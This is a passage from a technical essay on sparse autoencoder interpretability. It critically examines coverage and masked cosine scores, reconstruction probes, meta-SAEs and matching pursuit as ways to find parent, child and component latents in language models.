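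Direction and use are clearly related at the level of topics. But two latents can have a high phi without ever being active on the same token, because a block of 256 tokens can mention something blue in one sentence and a square in another.

Counting token by token removes that problem but leaves two others. Suppose a "dog" latent is active on 2% of tokens and a "greyhound" latent on 0.1%, always together with "dog". Phi is then only 0.22, because "dog" is usually active without "greyhound". If the "greyhound" latent instead absorbs "dog", so that the "dog" latent is never active on greyhounds, phi is about −0.004, close to the 0 expected for two unrelated latents.

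### Coverage and masked cosine similarity

Activation coverage deals with the difference in frequency by looking only at inputs where the child is active:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{inputs where parent and child are both active}}{\text{inputs where the child is active}}$$

"Dog" has a coverage of 1 for "greyhound" no matter how common other dogs are. In practice, researchers choose a threshold and count any pair with coverage above it as parent and child.

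Coverage, like any comparison of when two latents are active, does not separate hierarchy from composition. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a latent as the set of inputs on which it is active, and also considers the overlap of several such sets. In these terms, "blue square" is a conjunction if its set is exactly the overlap of the sets for "blue" and "square". Coverage only establishes that its set lies inside each of the other two, a weaker test that "Einstein" also passes with "scientist" and "German".

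Masked cosine similarity, which Bricken and colleagues introduced in *Towards Monosemanticity*, takes the strength of activation into account. It is the cosine between two latents' lists of activations, restricted to the tokens where one of them is active. With the child's tokens as the mask, it is

$$\text{MCS} = \frac{\sum_{x:\,f_c(x)>0} f_p(x)\,f_c(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_{x:\,f_c(x)>0} f_p(x)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{x:\,f_c(x)>0} f_c(x)^2}}.$$

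The original version computes this with each latent's tokens in turn and keeps the larger value. Bussmann and colleagues used only the child's tokens, so the score has a direction from parent to child. They also multiplied the score by the ratio of the child's highest activation to the parent's, and kept pairs scoring above 0.6.

Bussmann and colleagues also applied the score between SAEs of different sizes, which helps with absorption. In a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was no longer active on "Lily", which had its own latent. These two latents look unrelated within the larger SAE, but comparing the "Lily" latent with the broader latent in the smaller SAE still reveals the connection. They used such matches to draw family trees of latents,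 but cautioned against reading the trees as a full description of the model.

### Parents that are not parents

Cao and colleagues argue that coverage is necessary but not sufficient for one latent to be the parent of another. Their first counterexample is a latent active on 20% of tokens in GPT-2 Small. Its direction lies close to the first principal component of the activations, the direction along which they vary most, and it has no clear token-level meaning. Yet it had perfect coverage for most of the more specific latents that did have a clear token-level meaning.

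Chance alone does not explain this. If the two latents were independent, the expected coverage would be 0.2, the rate at which the parent is active. A child active n times would have perfect coverage with probability 0.2ⁿ. For five occurrences, that probability is about 0.03%, enough to expect about eight false children among this SAE's 24,576 latents. For a hundred, it is effectively zero.

Two explanations are more likely. A dense latent may be active on particular kinds of token, in which case a latent for a single word would have a coverage close to 1 or 0. This dense latent also comes from a Tree SAE, which allows each child to be active only when its assigned parent is, so any child assigned to it would have a coverage of 1 by design. A Tree SAE also tends to assign more children to parents that are active often.

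The second counterexample is a latent for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". Coverage correctly assigned it two children with related meanings, including one for "Monday", but also assigned it an unrelated child active on "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent was only weakly active on those party names, but coverage counts any activation above zero. Cao and colleagues found a similar unrelated child in a Matryoshka SAE, so the problem is not limited to Tree SAEs.

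Masked cosine similarity does not solve this problem, because it ignores overall scale. If the party latent's activation is steady and the time latent's activation is 0.1 on every party name, the score is 1, the same as if the time latent's activation were 10. The scaling factor used by Bussmann and colleagues does not help either, since it depends on the parent's highest activation across all tokens rather than on the child's tokens. Raising the threshold for counting the parent as active would remove some false pairs, but also real ones in which the child has partly absorbed the parent.

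Cao and colleagues tried four versions of the masked score, using either activation strengths or a yes-or-no value for whether each element was active, both with and without scaling. The yes-or-no version without scaling was best at finding related pairs. This cosine, computed on the child's tokens, equals the square root of the coverage, so it ranks pairs in the same order as coverage.

Coverage and decoder cosine also pick out different pairs. Among pairs with perfect coverage, the average absolute cosine was 0.044 in a Tree SAE and 0.060 in a standard SAE, compared with about 0.029 for random directions. But many of those pairs are presumably not real parent-child pairs, so the averages do not show that real parents and children are nearly perpendicular.

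### Adding a test of direction

Cao and colleagues therefore require a second condition, which they call the reconstruction condition. For directions of length 1, the score is

$$S = \min(d^* \cdot d_{\text{child}},\; d^* \cdot d_{\text{parent}}),$$

where d\* is the direction in which the model represents the child's concept. Taking the minimum means that a pair scores highly only if both latents help to reconstruct that concept.

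To estimate d\*, they train a linear probe to distinguish tokens on which the child is active from all others, and use the probe's weights. Using the child's encoder, which already detects these tokens, might be easier, but Cao and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, training makes it nearly perpendicular to the parent's direction. If k is the cosine between the two decoder directions, the child's encoder is roughly the child's direction minus k times the parent's. Its dot product with the parent's direction is then k − k, or zero, whether or not the two are related.

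The condition rejected both false parents. The dense latent aligned poorly with the probes for its ten best-covered children, and the time latent scored much lower for party names than for its real children. Coverage was still needed to rule out a latent for numerical prefixes as the parent of "Monday". That latent, active on "Mon" and "Poly", aligned with the probe for "Monday" slightly better than the time latent did.

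The probe learns from the child latent's own activity, so d\* represents whatever that latent detects, including its mistakes and omissions. The score also depends on how the probe separates the tokens. Suppose "dog" and "greyhound" have perpendicular directions, and greyhound tokens contain both. The probe that separates greyhounds from everything else by the widest margin uses only the "greyhound" direction, since tokens about other dogs also contain "dog". This perfect parent-child pair would therefore score 0. A probe that takes the difference between the two groups' averages would include almost as much "dog" as "greyhound", because most other tokens are not about dogs, and the score would be about 0.7. Real parents aligned well with Cao and colleagues' probes, but a low score could still come from the choice of probe.

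The condition also doesn't distinguish a parent from a part. The direction for "blue square" has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the direction for "blue", so "blue" can pass both tests.

### 114,762 pairs from one dictionary

Peng and colleagues used coverage on a much larger scale, with filters that deal with some of these problems. They took an SAE with 131,072 latents, trained on text embeddings from a Google model, and recorded which latents had an activation above 0.05 on each of about 90 million texts. A pair counted as parent and child if it met all of these conditions:

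| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Child active on at least 100 texts, and both active together on at least 100 | Exclude pairs with little data |
| Parent active more often than child | Set the direction and prevent loops |
| Lower end of the 95% confidence interval for coverage at least 0.70 | Require high coverage, especially for rare children |
| Child active on at most half of the parent's texts | Exclude near-duplicates |
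| Coverage at least five times the parent's overall rate of activity | Exclude parents that are active almost everywhere |

Under the third condition, 90 texts out of 100 counts as a coverage of at least 0.826, and 900 out of 1,000 as at least 0.880. The last condition would only just admit a parent like Cao and colleagues' dense latent. With perfect coverage and activity 20% of the time, its ratio is exactly five, which is the minimum, so any denser parent would fail.

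These filters left 154,316 pairs. Peng and colleagues then removed shortcuts, so that "food" is not a direct parent of "cheddar" if "cheese" comes between them. That left 114,762 pairs, about one in 75,000 of all those possible. Some form chains, such as food → potatoes → hash browns and music → jazz → John Coltrane.

With filters this strict, very few pairs should be due to chance, but some could reflect repetition in the data. Peng and colleagues note that the texts may contain duplicates. One latent in their food hierarchy responds to a standard notice about percent daily values, and its five example texts are nearly identical. A hundred texts like these may provide little more evidence than one. Peng and colleagues also chose which chains to display by reading example texts and looking for branches that were easy to interpret. Because they required a coverage of at least 0.70, they would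 miss any parent that its child has largely absorbed.

Even the convincing pairs involve different kinds of relationships. Cheddar is a kind of cheese, but another latent in the food hierarchy responds to questions about calories in fast food. This latent looks more like a combination of "fast food" and "nutritional information", since the same hierarchy has a latent for nutritional information that is active on questions about flounder and eggplant.

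## Can a second dictionary, trained on the first one's directions, find the parts?

A meta-SAE can compare "blue square" with "blue" and "square" together, which pairwise scores can't. It is an SAE trained to reconstruct each of another SAE's decoder directions as a sum of a few shared directions, called meta-latents. Bart Bussmann, Michael Pearce, Patrick Leask and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in a forum post, *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*. Leask and colleagues (2025), largely the same group, reported the main results.

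### From directions to meta-latents

To make a meta-SAE, researchers train an ordinary SAE and keep only its decoder directions, one per latent. These become the training data for a second, much smaller SAE, which approximates each direction $d_i$ as

$$d_i \approx b + \sum_j a_{ij}\, m_j.$$

Here $m_j$ is the direction of meta-latent $j$, $b$ is a constant vector, and $a_{ij}$ is the activation of meta-latent $j$ on latent $i$. The activations are nonnegative, and nearly all are zero.

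Leask and colleagues applied this to an SAE for GPT-2 Small with 49,152 latents, using 2,304 meta-latents. With 21 latents for every meta-latent, the meta-SAE can't give each latent its own meta-latent, so it does best by finding directions that many latents share. An average of four meta-latents are active per latent, though some latents have only one and others have six. The average meta-latent is therefore active on about 85 latents. Because 49,152 vectors make a small training set, they trained on it for 2,000 passes, compared with about 670 for the run in the forum post. The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions.

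These are some of the decompositions, with activations where the researchers gave them:

| Latent | Active meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Scientists (0.31), prominent figures (0.30), astronomy (0.25), German (0.21), electricity and energy (0.20), words starting with E (0.19) |
| Rugby | Sports activities, words starting with R, Ireland, sports leagues, activities and processes |
| Android | Mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |
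| "Parted", as in "parted ways" | Ending or stopping (0.35), phrases like "square off" (0.27), part or portion (0.27), crossings and boundaries (0.23), collaborations (0.18) |
| Democratic principles and social equality | Phrases about emotions, cultural identity and politics, personal development, regulation and policy |

The forum post describes the rugby, Android and democracy examples as slightly cherry-picked, whereas "parted" was a random choice.

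Feature absorption would produce some of these parts. The word "Einstein" always starts with E, so the Einstein latent can include the "starts with E" direction, and one fewer latent needs to be active. Bussmann, Pearce and Leask make the same argument for the other properties. Einstein is always German and always a physicist, so the sparsest solution is for his latent to include both.

The decomposition of the democracy latent is much less convincing. The most widely used meta-latent, active on 2% of all latents, has no clear meaning. According to the forum post, it may be an average of whatever the other meta-latents don't explain well. *Exploring Decomposability of SAE Features*, which was inspired by meta-SAEs, also found that many features break down intuitively, but many do not.

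To examine feature splitting, Bussmann, Pearce and Leask trained one meta-SAE on the decoders of eight SAEs of different widths. In the SAE with 24,576 latents, a latent for "talk" activated only one meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the SAE with 49,152 latents, the "talk" latent had split into several, most of which combined that meta-latent with others. For example, the latent for "talk" at the start of a sentence also activated a meta-latent for imperative verbs, and the latent for "let's talk about" also activated one for "let's". This fits Till's suggestion that wider SAEs learn longer combinations of the same features. But the result may partly reflect the training set. Broad latents recur in several of the eight SAEs, so giving them their own meta-latents lowers the meta-SAE's loss more.

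### Is 55% a lot?

Four directions will explain a little of any vector by luck. Cosines with random directions have a standard deviation of 1/√d, and the largest of m such values is about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above zero. The best of m random directions therefore has a cosine of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{d}}.$$

For 2,304 directions in 768 dimensions, this is 0.14. The share of a vector's squared length that one direction explains is the cosine squared, or 2.0% here. Subtracting that contribution and repeating the search on the remainder gives, after k picks, a total of about

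$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2 \ln m}{d}\right)^k,$$

which is 7.8% for four picks.

A dictionary designed for the job would not do much better. Jeong and Kim (2009), in *Sparse Linear Representation*, give a limit on how well any dictionary of a given size can approximate directions spread evenly over the whole space. With these numbers, it comes to about 8%, or 10% with smaller correction terms included. (The limit is exact only as the number of dimensions goes to infinity.)

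However, Leask and colleagues measured the meta-SAE on the same directions it had learned from. It could copy 2,304 of the 49,152 directions, which would explain 4.7% of the total, and use the copies as random directions to approximate the rest. That would raise the chance level to about 12%, still far below 55%.

Even so, 55% leaves much of a latent's direction unexplained. It corresponds to a cosine of about 0.74 between the direction and the meta-SAE's version of it. If the direction has length 1, the missing part has length 0.67, nearly as long as the part the meta-latents supply. For Einstein, the squares of the six activations add up to 0.37, which is the share they would explain if the six meta-latents were perpendicular. If they overlap, the share is higher. The forum post acknowledges the gap and suggests that the remainder may be unique to Einstein or may itself break down further.

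### The missing control

Chance levels calculated for evenly spread directions may be too low, because decoder directions are probably not evenly spread. If they lie mostly within a small part of the space, a small dictionary can approximate them better, even if none is made of parts. By the same formula, four picks would explain 55% of unrelated directions confined to about 85 of the 768 dimensions. Real decoder directions are probably less concentrated than that, but their concentration could account for some of the 55%.

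A better control would randomly generate 49,152 surrogate directions with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, rescale them to the same length, and train a new meta-SAE on them with the same settings. The surrogates would be as concentrated as the real directions but have no shared parts. The original result would be weak evidence of composition if the new meta-SAE explained 50% of the surrogates' variance, and much stronger evidence if it explained only 15%.

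No published meta-SAE study appears to have run this control. The closest is a baseline in the forum post, in which the meta-SAE's decoder directions are random. It tests whether learned meta-latents approximate the real latents better than random ones do, but not whether real latents are easier to approximate than surrogates.

In the discussion of the post, a reader objected that someone might be able to train a small, imperfect meta-SAE even on an ideal dictionary, by ignoring rare properties. One of the researchers replied that a meta-SAE would find nothing in an ideal SAE, because no structure would relate its latents. The researcher was unsure, however, whether such an SAE was possible or desirable. The surrogate control would help here too, by showing how much a meta-SAE explains when the latents have no such structure.

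*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary trained SAEs with random controls, in which key components stay frozen at random values. The controls scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained SAEs. In a separate test on synthetic data, three of four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

### Parts, averages and associations

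EleutherAI has since cited the meta-SAE results as an indication that SAE latents are not atomic. But even if the real directions scored much better than the surrogates, it would not follow that the meta-latents are parts of the latents they help reconstruct.

A meta-latent could be an average of latents that have nothing in common, and so be slightly active on each of them. The average of 85 perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 0.11 with each one, which is lower than any of Einstein's six activations. "Scientists" could reach 0.31 this way only if it were active on no more than about ten latents. Averaging therefore probably doesn't explain the Einstein result, unless his meta-latents are active on unusually few latents.

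A meta-latent could also stand for something that tends to occur with the latent but isn't part of it. The SAE that Leask and colleagues decomposed has an L0 of about 42, and SAEs whose L0 is too low mix correlated features. Texts about rugby probably mention Ireland more often than other texts do, and texts about Android may often mention the Californian cities where technology companies have offices. The rugby and Android directions may really contain "Ireland" and "Californian cities", in which case the meta-SAE has described them correctly, even though Ireland isn't part of rugby the way "blue" is part of "blue square".

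Other meta-latents look more like shared topics. "Cultural identity and politics" would fit almost any latent that is active in political writing. It places the democracy latent in a subject area without identifying its parts.

Even when the parts are real and the reconstruction is perfect, a meta-SAE may not find their exact directions. A meta-SAE with six meta-latents could rebuild all nine coloured shapes from three colours and three shapes. But it could do this equally well after adding any vector v to all three colours and subtracting it from all three shapes, because

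$$(\text{blue} + v) + (\text{square} - v) = \text{blue} + \text{square}.$$

Inputs that contained a colour without a shape could show which version is right, but a meta-SAE is trained only on the nine sums.

### The 73% matching test

To check whether the decompositions made sense, Leask and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, describe each latent from text that activated it. The model then described each meta-latent from the descriptions and top examples of all the latents on which that meta-latent was active. Finally, they gave it the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and had it pick that latent's description from five, four of which belonged to random latents. Across 1,000 latents, it was right 73% of the time, while guessing would give 20%.

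The descriptions clearly contain information about the right latent, but the test is easy. If the meta-latents are about sports leagues and words starting with R, the topic alone is enough to pick "rugby", which will usually be the only sport among five random options. In a post on automated interpretability, EleutherAI similarly calls randomly sampled counterexamples a weak test of an explanation's precision. A harder version would use closely related latents as the wrong answers. For the Einstein latent, these could include the Edison latent, since the two directions have a cosine of 0.47.

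The test is also somewhat circular, because each meta-latent's description was based partly on the latent that GPT-4o-mini later had to identify. With 85 latents per meta-latent, the effect may be small on average, but it would matter for meta-latents that are active on only a few latents. Regenerating the descriptions without the target latent would remove the problem.

A clear description also doesn't establish that a unit reflects something the model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs for language models with random weights often get automated interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. Randomly reassigning the real meta-latents among latents with similar topics would be a better check than running the matching test on a meta-SAE for surrogate directions, since surrogates have no activating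 text to describe.

### Do smaller SAEs find the same parts?

Comparing the meta-latents with ordinary latents gives stronger evidence that they are more than a convenient way to compress the decoder. Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar decoder direction from a smaller SAE and retrained the meta-SAE's encoder. The reconstructions became only slightly worse. The smaller SAEs were trained on activations and the meta-SAE on decoder directions, so two different kinds of training data led to similar directions.

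In an SAE with 3,072 latents, the latents with the highest cosine similarity to the Einstein latent were much like its meta-latents. They included science and scientists (0.39), prominent figures (0.37), Germany (0.31) and astronomical terms (0.30), but also Wikileaks, Airbnb and other organisations (0.29). In the large SAE, the closest latents included "physics", "astronomer" and Edison. The Edison latent is similar to the Einstein latent but isn't one of its parts, so the smaller dictionary gives a better list of candidate parts.

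But a latent in a smaller SAE can itself be a mixture rather than a simpler feature, because a narrow dictionary lacks room for every feature. A meta-SAE of similar size might learn the same mixtures. The match shows that the meta-latents are useful at that dictionary size, but not that they are the units the model uses.

The two methods also group the latents differently. In the forum post, Bussmann, Pearce and Leask linked two latents if they shared a meta-latent. They then separately linked two latents if both were similar to the same latent in the 3,072-latent SAE, choosing the threshold so that both sets of links were the same size. Only about 29% of the links matched. The two dictionaries contain similar directions but often differ in which of them make up a given latent.

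Another reader asked how a meta-SAE would differ from an ordinary SAE with the same number of latents. An ordinary SAE is trained on common concepts more often because they appear in more tokens, whereas a meta-SAE is trained on every latent equally often. The reader expected a meta-SAE to represent rare concepts in more detail and common ones in less. One of the researchers found this plausible and added that a meta-SAE also benefits from representing concepts that the original SAE split into many latents. A concept can therefore get a meta-latent partly because the original SAE devoted many latents to it.

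The same researcher expected that using sparse regression to write each large-SAE latent as a sum of a few latents from a smaller SAE would give many similar results, but had not checked. They thought the main advantages of a meta-SAE were that it takes less compute to train than another ordinary SAE and gives more control over the number of parts. They saw the post's main contribution as evidence that latents are not atomic, which other methods would probably also show.

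### Moving Tokyo to Paris, in part

If "German" is a part of the Einstein latent, changing that part should change what the model predicts about Einstein's nationality but not about other facts. Bussmann, Pearce and Leask tried this kind of edit on cities. GPT-2 Small predicts that Tokyo is in Japan, that it is in Asia, that its language is Japanese and that its currency is the yen. Replacing the whole Tokyo latent with the Paris latent changed all four predictions to those for Paris.

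Editing the meta-latents allowed a narrower change. The edit removed three of Tokyo's meta-latents, labelled as city references, names starting with T, and references to Japan, and added one of Paris's, for features of Romance languages. The model then gave French as the language and the euro as the currency, but still gave Japan as the country and Asia as the continent. However, Japan went from over 300 times as likely as France to less than three times as likely.

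The evidence is weak for other reasons too. The researchers tried all 256 combinations of the two cities' meta-latents, with four to remove and four to add. They found edits for only four of the fifteen possible ways to change one or more of the four attributes. One edit moved Tokyo to France by adding a meta-latent labelled "-us substrings", which has no obvious connection to the country. The forum post calls this explanation unsatisfactory and describes the experiment as an informal case study.

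### Meta-SAEs as a score

Bussmann and colleagues used meta-SAEs to compare two types of dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. They reason that if a meta-SAE explains a lot of the variance in a dictionary's decoder, the dictionary's latents share a lot of information. For the largest dictionaries, with 36,864 latents, meta-SAEs explained 55% of the decoder variance for a standard BatchTopK SAE and 42% for a Matryoshka SAE. The gap was larger for wider dictionaries.

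This 55% is not comparable to the 55% for GPT-2. In the Gemma experiment, each meta-SAE was a quarter the size of the dictionary it decomposed, so it could explain 25% of the variance by copying a quarter of the directions. The GPT-2 meta-SAE could explain less than 5% that way. A meta-SAE as large as the original dictionary could copy every direction and explain all of the variance. A score therefore means little without the size of the meta-SAE and the number of meta-latents active at once.

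Both were the same for the two Gemma dictionaries, so the 13-point gap between them is more informative. The gap is also consistent with the lower absorption and lower decoder cosines of Matryoshka SAEs. But near-duplicates or directions concentrated in fewer dimensions would also raise the score, so the gap alone isn't enough to conclude that the BatchTopK SAE has more composed latents.

### Meta-SAEs as a training penalty

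In April 2026, Levinson proposed training the two SAEs together, so that the main SAE avoids directions that the meta-SAE can easily rebuild. The penalty for latent i is

$$p_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat{d}_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\hat{d}_i$ is the meta-SAE's version of the direction. The penalty is 1 if the two match exactly and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ². The main SAE's loss is then

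$$L = L_{\text{SAE}} + \lambda_2\, \frac{1}{n} \sum_i p_i.$$

Training alternates between the two SAEs. The main SAE takes ten steps while the meta-SAE stays fixed, which moves each direction away from its current reconstruction. The meta-SAE then takes five steps to fit the updated directions.

Levinson tested this on GPT-2 Large, using an SAE with 20,480 latents, 64 active per token, and a meta-SAE with 1,800 meta-latents, eight active per latent. He compared each result with that of an otherwise identical SAE trained without the penalty. To measure how much latents' activity overlaps, he averaged the absolute phi coefficient over all pairs of latents. Each cell below gives the change in that average, with the change in reconstruction error in brackets.

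| Penalty strength | σ² = 0.3 | σ² = 1.0 | σ² = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ₂ = 0.1 | −1.9% (+2.0%) | −3.8% (+3.5%) | −3.5% (+1.8%) |
| λ₂ = 0.3 | −1.5% (+5.5%) | −7.5% (+9.3%) | −4.4% (+5.7%) |
| λ₂ = 1.0 | +3.8% (+13.1%) | +2.8% (+19.6%) | +2.6% (+13.5%) |

He selected the setting with the 7.5% reduction. Replacing the real activations with that SAE's reconstructions raised the language model's prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the SAE without the penalty. At the highest penalty, phi rose and reconstruction became much worse. Levinson suggests that such a strong penalty forces directions apart even when they share real structure. He also writes that the effect grows steadily with λ₂, but the results at λ₂ = 1.0 contradict this.

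The 7.5% reduction may also be partly due to the choice of baseline. The baseline SAE, trained without the penalty, had an average absolute phi of 0.00227, and the selected SAE had about 0.00210. Four other SAEs without the penalty, which Levinson trained to measure random variation, averaged 0.00215 and varied by only about 0.00001. Compared with those, the reduction is about 2%. He doesn't explain why the original baseline was so much higher.

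A lower phi is not clearly a sign of atomic latents. Suppose the nine coloured shapes are equally common. In the nine-latent dictionary, no two latents are active together, so every pair has a phi of −0.125. In the six-latent dictionary, two colours or two shapes have a phi of −0.5, while a colour and a shape have a phi of 0. The average absolute value is 0.125 for the composed dictionary and 0.2 for the one with separate colours and shapes, so the composed dictionary is better by this measure.

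Levinson's other evidence avoids this problem. A language model wrote a description of each latent, then had to use it to tell real examples of the latent's activity from altered ones. The average score, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose 7.6%, from 0.230 without the penalty to 0.248 with it. But when he matched latents between the two SAEs by direction, the penalised version scored higher in only 51.6% of pairs, so the increase was not widespread.

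His examples mostly involve ambiguous words. One latent for "let" became three, for suggestions ("let's go"), changes of topic ("let me now turn to") and permission. The new latents are more specific, but two of them have descriptions that predict their activity less well than the original's did (the three scored 0.646, 0.273 and 0.497, compared with 0.641 for the original). The split also separates alternative meanings (*A or B*), so it doesn't show whether the penalty breaks up combinations (*A and B*) such as "blue square".

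Results for the larger Gemma 2 9B are more tentative, because the SAEs had not finished training. Changes in phi were small and inconsistent. Only the setting Levinson had chosen for GPT-2 Large clearly improved the description score, by 8.6% on about 1,000 latents.

### Does resisting a meta-SAE make a latent atomic?

Random directions are among the hardest for a meta-SAE to rebuild, yet they are not features. A latent's penalty can therefore fall whether the latent moves towards its true direction or away from it, as long as the meta-SAE rebuilds it less accurately. The reconstruction term limits how far the latent can move, but the 9.3% increase in error suggests that some latents moved in the wrong direction or that the lost combinations had been useful.

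A composed latent can also go undetected if no other latent shares its parts. In a dictionary that contains "blue square" and "red circle" but no other coloured shapes, a meta-SAE gains nothing by learning "blue" or "square" separately. Conversely, atomic latents can look composed if they share a component. The latents for several dog breeds may share a "dog" component because the model represents the breeds that way, and a penalty that removes it would make the dictionary less faithful to the model.

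Levinson's penalty also depends on one particular meta-SAE, which always lags slightly behind the dictionary it is being trained to rebuild. Training a new meta-SAE on the finished dictionary would show whether the dictionary's directions are hard to rebuild in general or only for the meta-SAE used in the penalty. He does not report such a test.

Passing the test would not be enough either, because a meta-SAE depends only on how the directions are arranged relative to one another. In the toy network that Anders, Neo and colleagues built, a meta-SAE could rebuild the composed directions and the true ones equally well.

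## Can matching pursuit find the parts?

A meta-SAE has to learn a set of parts and fit the latents with them at the same time. With matching pursuit, a researcher supplies the candidate parts, and a simple algorithm builds a given vector by adding one candidate at a time. *Matching pursuits with time-frequency dictionaries* (Mallat and Zhang, 1993) introduced this algorithm as a way to write a signal as a sum of waveforms. Interpretability researchers use it to decompose a single decoder direction or to replace the encoder of an SAE.

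### The algorithm

Ideally, one would try every combination of candidates and keep the best. But there are about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose five candidates from a list of 131,072. Davis, Mallat and Zhang (1994), in *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions*, note that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Matching pursuit instead takes the best single candidate at each step. If d is the vector to decompose and every candidate has length 1, the steps are:

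1. Set the residual r, which is the part of d still unexplained, to d itself.
2. Calculate the dot product of r with every candidate.
3. Choose the candidate m with the largest dot product, ignoring signs. Its coefficient is c = r · m.
4. Subtract c times m from r.
5. Return to step 2, unless r is short enough or the number of steps has reached a limit.

Each subtraction shortens the residual, but an early coefficient that was too large stays too large unless the algorithm chooses the same candidate again. *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad, 1993) fixed this by changing step 4. After each choice, it uses least squares to refit the coefficients of all the candidates chosen so far, and the residual is what that fit leaves over. The residual is then perpendicular to every chosen candidate, so the algorithm never needs to choose one twice. With M candidates, it finishes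 in at most M steps, whereas the plain version may approach the answer without reaching it.

In one test, the signal was a combination of three waveforms from a dictionary of 351. Orthogonal matching pursuit rebuilt it in exactly three steps, while plain matching pursuit needed about 20 times as much computation. On another signal, the orthogonal version took fewer steps but needed three to eight times as much computation for the same accuracy, because of the refitting.

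### A near-parallel candidate

Suppose a latent's direction is d = (0.8, 0.6, 0), where the first dimension stands for "blue" and the second for "square". The candidates include both parts, but also a latent for "blue square".

| Candidate | Direction | Dot product with d |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
| Square | (0, 1, 0) | 0.60 |
| Blue square | (0.707, 0.707, 0) | 0.99 |

Matching pursuit chooses "blue square", which leaves a residual of (0.1, −0.1, 0), whose squared length is 2% of that of d. If the researcher accepts an error of up to 5%, the algorithm stops there, so the latent has a single part and neither "blue" nor "square" is chosen.

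Letting the algorithm continue doesn't necessarily help. "Blue" and "square" now tie in magnitude, with dot products of 0.1 and −0.1. If the algorithm selects "blue", the orthogonal version gives 0.85 × blue square + 0.2 × blue. This answer is exact and has two terms, as does 0.8 × blue + 0.6 × square, so even an exhaustive search couldn't separate them by counting terms. Preferring small coefficients would make matters worse by favoring the answer with "blue square", whose coefficients add up to 1.05 rather than 1.4.

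The tie arises because all three candidates lie in one plane. If "blue square" tilts slightly out of it, to (0.70, 0.70, 0.14), then "blue" and "square" are the only pair that rebuilds d exactly. The algorithm still chooses "blue square" first, with a dot product of 0.98 and 4% left over. But this time the orthogonal version recovers if it keeps going. It adds "blue", then "square", and the third refit sets the coefficient of "blue square" to zero. With a 5% tolerance, it would have stopped two steps too early. The plain version, without refitting, would need about a hundred more steps to halve that coefficient.

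### When recovery is guaranteed

Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, gave conditions under which orthogonal matching pursuit must find the right parts. The simplest uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two candidates. If d is an exact sum of k candidates, the algorithm is certain to find them when

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}.$$

The guarantee requires μ to be below 0.33 for two parts and below 0.14 for four. Dictionaries of latents seldom have a μ anywhere near this low. Two dog breeds, each made of "dog" and a breed-specific direction of equal length, have a cosine of 0.5. One such pair among the candidates removes the guarantee even for two parts. Enough unrelated candidates can also break the condition. Among 131,072 random directions in 3,072 dimensions, the closest pair would have a cosine of about 0.12, which rules out a guarantee for five or more parts.

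This condition covers the worst case, and the algorithm often succeeds even when it isn't met. Tropp's sharper condition applies to one particular set of true parts. Every other candidate has a closest approximation that is a combination of those parts. If the absolute values of the coefficients in that combination add up to less than 1 for every other candidate, the algorithm finds the right parts.

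Siblings can be harmless by this test. Suppose the true parts are "dog" and whatever distinguishes greyhounds, and the list also contains a "poodle" latent. "Poodle" is 0.71 × dog plus something unrelated to either part, so its total is 0.71 and it can't displace "dog". But "blue square" is 0.71 × blue + 0.71 × square, so its total is 1.41 and it fails the test. So does any other candidate that is an equal mixture of two or more perpendicular true parts. A dictionary full of composed latents is therefore a poor place to look for their parts, and a researcher who suspects composition has reason to think the dictionary is full of them.

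### Candidates, signs and stopping

The choice of candidates affects the result more than anything else. If they come from the target latent's own dictionary, the researcher has to remove the target and any near-duplicates, which would otherwise explain the whole direction in one step. A smaller SAE has fewer specific latents that could match the target directly, but its latents may be mixtures because of hedging. A larger SAE is more likely to contain the simple features, but also a close copy of the target or longer combinations that include it.

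In *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) used activations recorded from the model as candidates instead of training a dictionary. Each candidate is labelled with the prompt and token it came from. When matching pursuit can't reconstruct a new activation well enough from the existing candidates, the method adds that activation to the list. This takes about 1% of the time needed to train an SAE. On two Pythia models, replacing the real activations with ITDA's reconstructions harmed the model's predictions about as much as using an SAE's reconstructions, or slightly more. On Gemma 2 2B, ITDA's reconstructions did substantially more harm than an SAE's.

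These candidates are easy to label but a bad choice for finding parts, because an activation recorded at the word "Einstein" contains everything the model represents at that point in the text, including grammar and topic. Writing one activation as a sum of others can show which contexts are similar, but the activations in the sum are no simpler than the original.

A researcher using matching pursuit also has to decide whether to allow negative coefficients. An SAE adds its latents with positive activations only, so a researcher looking for the parts of "blue square" might allow only positive coefficients. But that would miss the negative amounts that hedging can mix in. Allowing negative coefficients creates a different problem, because "blue" is also "blue square" minus "square". If those two latents are the candidates, matching pursuit breaks "blue" down into a more complex latent and a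 correction. With positive coefficients only, it stops after "blue square" and leaves half of the squared length of "blue" unexplained, so the researcher can at least see that the fit is poor.

The stopping rule determines how many parts there seem to be. A fixed error tolerance can hide the parts, as in the example, and a fixed number of steps produces that many parts whether or not they exist. One could instead stop when the next candidate removes no more of the remaining squared length than the best of equally many random directions. With 131,072 random candidates in 3,072 dimensions, the best one removes about 0.8%, so a step that removes 5% has probably found something real, but a step that removes 1% may not have.

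### The "transform" latent

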